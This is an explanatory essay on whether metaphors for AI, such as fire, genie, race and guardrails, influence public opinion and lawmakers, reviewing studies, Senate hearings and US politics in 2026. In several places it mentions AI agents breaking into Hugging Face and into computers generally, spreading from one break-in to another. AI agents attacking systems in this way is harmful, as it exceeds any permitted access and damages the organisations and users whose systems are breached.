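Testing this would require separating the metaphor from the information it carries. "AI is a grass fire" tells people that harm spreads quickly, and they might react in the same way to a plain sentence saying so. A researcher could divide people into four groups, each of which reads one of these descriptions of AI systems that break into computers:

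| | Plain wording | Fire metaphor |
|---|---|---|
| Slow spread | Staff have time to stop one break-in before it leads to another | A break-in is a spark from a campfire, and people have time to step on it |
| Fast spread | One break-in leads to several more before staff can respond | A break-in is a spark in dry grass, and it spreads before people can step on it |

Everyone would then say in which year governments must start work on binding rules and, separately, how bad the harm would be and how strict the rules should be. If people who read about dry grass chose an earlier year than people who read the plain description of fast spread, the metaphor itself would have added urgency. If both groups chose the same year, the urgency would have come from the information about speed.

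The experiment would need about 1,300 people in each group, or 5,200 altogether, to have an 80 percent chance of detecting a *d* of 0.11. If the fire metaphor's effect were 0.04, as Brugman and colleagues found for metaphorical words, it would need about 39,000 altogether. A null result from a small experiment would therefore be weak evidence that the metaphor has no effect, and a huge effect would be somewhat suspect.

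The researcher should also vary the speaker. In the Oxford experiment, a message's credibility was one of the main influences on how serious the risk seemed. Readers might respond differently to a fire metaphor from a firefighter, a senator or the head of an AI company. If only the company's head used the metaphor, the researcher couldn't separate its effect from the speaker's.

### After the survey

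The crime experiments and the one by Bingaman and colleagues measured people's opinions soon after they had read a few sentences. Someone who wants a law next year needs the effect to last longer. Brugman and colleagues don't settle whether it does, because they used only the first measurement from experiments that measured opinions repeatedly.

The effect of a metaphor could grow over time. In the 2011 crime study, the beast group was more likely to want information about police and prisons. If people kept choosing information this way, each article could give them another reason to see crime as a beast. But the researchers observed only one choice, and in real life people also come across articles they weren't looking for.

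In public debate, people usually answer one metaphor for AI with an opposing one. If one senator calls AI a grass fire, another will soon call it electricity. In the 2020 survey, people who read both the hopeful and the frightening statements averaged 2.55, between the averages of the two groups that read only one kind. We would expect this if opposing messages partly cancel out, but the differences were too small to confirm it.

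People can also support regulation without caring much about it. Wilson cites a 2023 survey in which 67 percent of American adults thought AI was at least moderately likely to become more intelligent than people, while 72 percent worried little or not at all about its risks. A metaphor that raised support for regulation by a few points might not change how many people cared enough to call their representative.

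Politicians may react differently from the students and members of the public in these experiments. Bingaman and colleagues point out that most people have little first-hand knowledge of new technology, so they rely on how the media present it. A legislator on a technology committee has staff, briefings and lobbyists, and may have heard these comparisons many times. Legislators with only a few minutes to prepare for a vote, however, may know no more than the public.

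## Have metaphors moved lawmakers? Evidence from speeches and laws

A senator who calls AI a genie may have changed position after hearing the comparison, or may have wanted a lively way to express an existing position. Experiments on volunteers can't show which is more common among politicians. Some evidence comes from court rulings, surveys, hearing transcripts and the American political fight over AI that began in the summer of 2026.

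### Five places where a metaphor could act

In his review for the Institute for Law & AI, Maas describes five points at which metaphors can influence technology policy. Metaphors can affect what people invent, which researchers study the effects, which problems reach the political agenda, how officials understand their options, and how courts apply the law.

The first two are the hardest to check. For example, Soviet philosophers in the 1950s rejected the idea of a thinking machine and came to treat computers only as tools to think with. Maas reports that this held back the field, and that the Soviet Academy of Sciences didn't recognise the label "AI" until 1987. But Soviet science had many other problems, so it is hard to say how much the metaphor contributed to the delay.

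Maas cites the argument that campaigns against blinding lasers and antipersonnel mines were helped by vivid attention to the injuries these weapons cause, while similar talk of "killer robots" has achieved less. Countries agreed to ban blinding lasers in 1995, before any army had used them widely, so this would be an encouraging precedent for early rules. However, a photograph of a mine victim is evidence, not a metaphor. Armies could also give up blinding lasers without losing much, whereas many of them want autonomous weapons. Either difference could explain why the "killer robots" language has had less effect.

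Maas's example from policymaking is nanotechnology, which people compared early on with asbestos and genetically modified organisms. Asbestos makes people ill decades after they breathe it in, so regulators who wait for patients to appear act too late. Scientists could test the comparison with asbestos. In 2008, researchers put long carbon nanotubes into the abdomens of mice and found damage like that from asbestos. This gave officials a better reason to worry than the comparison alone, although the comparison may have helped to suggest the experiment.

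The influence of metaphors is easiest to document in court, because judges write down their reasons. In the mid-2000s, American judges in cases about search engines and censorship tended to compare search results to newspaper editorials. This favoured the search companies, because the US constitution protects an editor's choices. Lawyers are now arguing over comparisons for image generators. Artists who sued the makers of image generators called the programs "sophisticated collage tools", while others compare them to an art inspector who measures every picture and copies none. A judge could still choose a comparison to justify a decision already made, but the comparison becomes part of the law that later judges read.

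Maas's atlas lists 55 comparisons for AI and what each would lead an official to notice. He sorts them by what AI is (a brain, an alien), how it works (an evolutionary process), how people relate to it (a slave, a frontier), what people use it for (a weapon, the new electricity) and what side effects it has (a pollutant). Someone who thinks of AI as a product will notice safety standards for goods, and someone who thinks of it as a weapon will worry about who else has it. These predictions are sensible, but the atlas doesn't record how often officials responded in these ways.

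### What the public compares AI to

Cheng, Niederhoffer and colleagues (2025), in *From tools to thieves*, asked 12,933 Americans recruited online to complete the sentence "AI is like…" and explain why. They surveyed about 1,000 people a month, in 12 of the months between May 2023 and August 2024. They threw out answers that looked as if ChatGPT had written them, which left 11,790 metaphors. Software grouped these by meaning, and the researchers merged the groups by hand into 20 dominant metaphors.

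The most common metaphors were a tool and a brain, at 10 percent each, followed by a search engine (9 percent), an assistant (8 percent) and a robot (8 percent). Only 57 people, or 0.5 percent, called AI a thief. Fire, nuclear weapons and races are not among the 20 metaphors, although one person did compare AI to giving a caveman an object that makes fire. This is partly because the question asked for the best metaphor for how AI *works*. People might have given more alarming answers if they had been asked what AI could do to the world.

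Cheng and colleagues also measured how human the metaphors made AI sound. They used a language model to estimate whether "he" or "she" would fit each sentence better than "it", as in "he is a teacher". The share of human-like metaphors rose by 34 percent over the period. On separate measures, warmth rose by 41 percent and competence fell by 8 percent. People increasingly described AI as a teacher, friend or assistant, and less often as a computer or search engine.

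These metaphors helped predict how much people trusted AI and how willing they were to use it, but the survey had no questions about regulation. Somebody who thinks of AI as a friend may see no hurry to regulate it, or may want the law to protect children from an AI friend run by a company. The survey also ended almost two years before AI agents broke into Hugging Face, so it is weak evidence of what voters thought in the autumn of 2026.

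### What scholars, journalists and officials write

The linguist Brigitte Nerlich found a change in the opposite direction. In *Observing shifts in metaphors for AI*, on the blog Making Science Public, she compares lists of metaphors she made in 2024 and 2025 with help from the AI model Claude. The 2024 list had many oracles, wizards, assistants and Swiss army knives, while the 2025 list had funhouse mirrors, snake oil and "theft-tech". She describes this as a move from hype to critique, and thinks it came within months of AI's mass adoption, whereas criticism of social media took decades to catch on.

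Nerlich took the 2024 metaphors from public discussion and the 2025 ones from academic papers. Professors who study technology were probably more critical of it than the people advertising it in both years. She acknowledges that the metaphors came from different people and that the two lists overlap. To show that society had changed its mind, she would need to compare the same kind of source in both years.

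The type of publication makes a difference elsewhere too. *Method, Mind, and Morality* found that news articles gave relatively more space to components of AI systems, such as smart home devices, while Twitter posts gave more to issues such as European law. Nerlich's survey of the research, *Metaphors for AI*, also on Making Science Public, reports that media coverage describes AI development as a war, a race or a dance. It also reports that researchers who studied the European Union's AI Act found rather bland metaphors, such as a journey or a tool, alongside war. The EU therefore passed one of the world's most detailed AI laws without much vivid imagery in the text. (Politicians may have used plenty of it while they argued over the draft.)

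Such studies are hard to combine because they use different names for the same metaphor, such as "war", "conflict" or "battle". To address this, Stone (2026) proposes a standard list of 49 frames in *Narrative Frames*. He sorted 685 metaphors from an existing database into themes, then compared the themes with 82 earlier studies of political language. "Arms race" combines two of these frames, war and race. Stone thinks war frames create a sense of urgency and can justify extreme measures, while race frames encourage rushed decisions.

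These are predictions about effects, and Stone didn't test them or count how often the frames occur in AI policy. He also hasn't checked whether two people using his list would sort the same speech the same way. If they would, researchers could use the list to count metaphors consistently across thousands of speeches.

### Genies and gold in the Senate

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) studied six Senate hearings on AI from 2023 and 2024, with 21 witnesses and about 15 hours of testimony. She argues that senators took up three ideas from the technology industry: AI will bring enormous benefits, nobody can stop it, and American companies must lead.

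The second idea came with a metaphor. At the first hearing, in May 2023, Senator Cory Booker said there was no way to put the genie back in the bottle. At the third, in September, William Dally of the chipmaker Nvidia told the senators that "the AI genie is already out of the bottle". Booker wasn't repeating Dally's testimony, and the phrase is so common that Dally didn't need to get it from Booker either.

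In Cheng and colleagues' survey, 4 percent of people also compared AI to a genie or a similar magical being, but they mostly meant that it has impressive powers. The senators' comparison implies that AI can't be undone and that the time for prevention has passed.

Senator Richard Blumenthal compared AI development to a gold rush. He said a pause wasn't going to happen because everybody was trying to get to the gold, with no rules and few law enforcers. Leach concludes that belief in AI's inevitability left Blumenthal unwilling to consider slowing it down or limiting the companies' power. Yet that same September, Blumenthal and Senator Josh Hawley proposed a licensing system for advanced AI that would have limited the companies considerably. The gold rush comparison gives a reason to doubt that companies will pause development, but also a reason to regulate them quickly.

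Leach's better evidence is about hedges that were dropped. Sam Altman told the first hearing that AI might one day help to cure cancer, but added that current systems couldn't. At the second hearing, Blumenthal listed curing cancer among AI's "enormously productive uses" without that caveat. This time the witness spoke first, and we would expect a claim to lose its caveat if it passed from a witness to a senator. Still, Blumenthal could have heard the claim from many other people, and Leach gives examples rather than counting how often senators repeated witnesses' claims without the hedges.

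### Parties and their frames

A much larger study suggests that politicians mostly describe AI in ways that suit their parties. Chueri and Törnberg (2026), in *Meeting the Coming Wave*, collected 1,514,950 speeches given in 33 national parliaments between January 2023 and April 2026. A language model picked out 5,317 that dealt with AI and work. It recorded whether each speaker treated AI as a threat, an opportunity or both, and what the speaker wanted done about it. The model was not given the speaker's party.

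About nine in ten radical-left speeches that took a clear view treated AI as a threat to work. In liberal, conservative, Christian democratic and radical-right parties, 80 to 86 percent of such speeches treated it as an opportunity. Speakers who saw a threat leaned towards regulation, while those who saw an opportunity overwhelmingly wanted to support AI's adoption. Workers whose jobs are at risk from automation are more likely to vote for the radical right, yet its politicians talked about AI much as other right-wing parties did.

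These party families are older than the current debate about AI, so its metaphors can't have created them. That makes it likely that ideology influences how politicians describe AI. However, the study looked at how politicians frame AI's effects on jobs, not at metaphors or catastrophic risks. It also leaves some room for persuasion, because social democrats mentioned threat and opportunity about equally often, and speakers who saw a threat usually wanted different policies from those who saw an opportunity. If a good comparison can change a politician's mind, that seems most likely to happen in a party without a settled view.

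Chueri and Törnberg also found that governing parties were more likely than opposition parties to call AI an opportunity, after allowing for ideology, country and year. Ministers may know more about AI's benefits, or they may just want to sound in control.

### September 2026

The American debate in the autumn of 2026 followed the Hugging Face break-in and the "Pacing the Frontier" letter, both in July. In the second week of September Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic with a public warning, and on 12 September Dario Amodei called for slower development. Amodei's two main reasons, according to ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026), were the break-in and AI's growing ability to build its own successors. He compared the agents to a swarm, which suggests something that spreads quickly and has no leader to arrest. Altman agreed, saying that American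 competitive pressure didn't justify recklessness.

The next day Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House of Representatives, said that if Congress "just races in" to regulate AI, "we will lose the race to China". WYSO's *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown* (2026) quotes him adding that the country needed "steady hands at the wheel". He used racing to describe both hasty lawmaking, which he presented as dangerous, and companies' competition with China, which he presented as necessary.

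On 14 September President Trump called the idea of AI destroying humanity a "hoax". He opposed new controls, arguing that the government already had great criminal and regulatory power over AI companies, that China would benefit from limits, and that it was suspicious for an industry to ask for rules that could bankrupt it. He compared the warnings to those about climate change, which he also considers a hoax. He also compared them to the Russia investigation and his two impeachments, according to The New Republic's *Trump Tries to Push AI Conspiracy in Order to Protect His Agenda*.

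He chose kinder comparisons for AI itself, predicting that it would be bigger than oil, gold, diamonds or the internet. According to Financial Express' *‘Fear plays into China’s hands’* (2026), he also called data centres the "oil of the next 20, 25 years". These comparisons suggest decades of benefits and include no date of harm. If the danger is a hoax, there is no *H*, and therefore no deadline for starting work on a law.

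Fifteen days later, Trump signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence with the leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. The companies promised internal controls, a team to check them, an outside auditor and oversight by an independent board committee. Trump called the accord "morally binding" and compared it to a constitution (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). A constitution binds people because courts and officials enforce it. The accord set no penalties and had no means of enforcement, according to NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026).

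IANS's *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord* quotes a line that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" over time, which left a law possible but set no date. The same day, Trump ordered the executive branch to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence". People who fear AI had long used almost the same word for what they feared most. Trump meant it as praise, saying that "super is the best word of all", and the new term didn't commit him to regulating AI any sooner.

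### From November to the December bills

In early November Trump said "I don't mind guardrails", as long as they didn't leave the United States far behind China, according to Reuters' *Trump says AI risks can be managed...* (2026). Democrats won both houses of Congress in the midterm elections that month. Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (2026) reports that on 19 November Trump told foreign leaders that AI's "bad elements" needed careful management but that "we oppose any form of robust regulation".

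Transformer's *The strongest AI bills yet* (2026) describes three major proposals that members of Congress had put forward by 4 December. Each would set up a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before an advanced model is released, much as drug law does for new drugs. The SAFE AI Act would let the government require limits on how fast AI's capabilities grow, which is close to Amodei's idea of pacing.

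The bills' supporters may have taken these designs from the comparisons, or from detailed proposals that don't depend on them. Even after a vote, most of the SAFE AI Act's measures would take 18 months to start, so if it passed in January 2027, they would begin in mid-2028.

### Incidents, money and votes

The incidents best explain why so many people argued about AI at once. Amodei cited the Hugging Face attack, and Basu presents the accord as Washington's response to an alarming run of safety failures. But the incidents don't explain which side people took. Amodei saw the attack as a reason to slow down, while Trump had known about it for two months when he called the danger a hoax.

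Companies had access to the president. Altman met him the week before the "hoax" posts, and on the day of the posts Nvidia's Jensen Huang took his call on stage and agreed that people were too alarmed. The companies wanted different things, so "the industry" didn't simply get its way, but both camps could sign an accord that let companies police themselves. Trump's own investments may also have mattered. The New Republic points out that he had spent millions of dollars on shares in technology companies. David Sacks also accused AI companies of self-interest, saying they wanted to slow down because a damaging cyberattack could leave them with huge legal bills.

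Voters gave politicians a reason to be careful. Many didn't want data centres nearby and worried about jobs and their children's education, according to The Indian Express' *‘A sick conspiracy’* (2026). One survey in August found that 75 percent opposed data centres in their own communities. This might explain why Trump sounded friendlier to guardrails around the election and firmer against them two weeks later. But he called the danger a hoax only seven weeks before the vote, which fits poorly with trying to win over worried voters. He was also speaking to foreign leaders on 19 November, and may have mainly wanted to stop their governments from regulating American companies.

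### Positions first, metaphors second?

Trump opposed heavy regulation before he made any of his remarks that autumn. In a June executive order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), the White House had already refused to stifle innovation with "overly burdensome regulation". Basu (2026), in *I am the Hoax Buster*, argues that Trump was translating a long technical debate into the language he had used about his opponents for a decade. On this account, the word "hoax" signaled to his supporters which side to take but did not influence his own decision.

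Trump's use of "guardrails" also suggests that the metaphor had little influence on him. On 13 September he said the country could put up guardrails. The next day he said the only guardrail AI needed was a strong and smart president. By early November he didn't mind them. The word could mean a law, a promise by companies or Trump, so using it hardly limited what he could do next. Nerlich knew of no academic study of "guardrails" in AI safety when she surveyed the field, but she quotes the science policy scholar Jack Stilgoe, who asked whether people on a dangerous path need guardrails or a different path.

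A vague metaphor could still affect legislation by helping people who disagree to work together. Maas makes this point about the phrase "ethical AI", which different groups can support for different reasons. A Republican who would never vote for "robust regulation" might vote for the same bill if it were described as "guardrails", without changing their beliefs about AI.

The race metaphor is harder to dismiss because it appears at the start of both the White House's July 2025 AI strategy and an executive order from the same year, which Ballotpedia's *Executive Order* (2025) reproduces. Perhaps Trump wanted fewer rules and used the race to justify having fewer, or perhaps years of hearing about a race persuaded him that rules were dangerous. China is a competitor, so he could have reached the same view without the metaphor. The events of one autumn aren't enough to show which explanation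 is right.

### Telling cause from decoration

A claim that a metaphor changed a politician's mind needs, at minimum, evidence that the metaphor came before the change. Booker's genie doesn't meet that standard. *CoCoHD* (2024), a dataset of congressional hearings, could help because it lets researchers follow language across hearings and committees and study each participant separately. They could look for members who changed their position on AI after hearing a new comparison from a witness.

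They would also need a comparison group, because a member who changed position in September 2026 had heard about the break-in as well as the swarm. Senators who missed a hearing might work as that group if they belonged to the same party and had previously taken the same position. Even then, the senators who attend hearings on AI are probably the ones who already care about it.

Parties that move from opposition into government offer another test. If their members start calling AI an opportunity within weeks of taking office, their new role is a more likely cause than a new metaphor. Chueri and Törnberg have speeches from before and after several elections, but they do not claim that entering government caused the difference they found.

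Lawmakers' private papers might show whether a metaphor shaped a particular bill. Suppose a senator's staff agreed on a licensing bill in June and tested "guardrails" against "safety rules" in a poll in August. The metaphor would then have been at most a way to promote the bill. If the staff had instead compared AI to a new drug in an early memo and copied the stages of a drug trial, the comparison would have shaped the bill's content.

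An experiment would be more convincing. Researchers could send state legislators a briefing on AI break-ins that gives everyone the same facts and adds a fire metaphor for a randomly chosen half. They could then record who sponsored a bill and when it would take effect. The United States has more than 7,000 state legislators, enough to detect an effect as large as the average in Brugman and colleagues' review, but not one as small as they found for metaphorical words alone.
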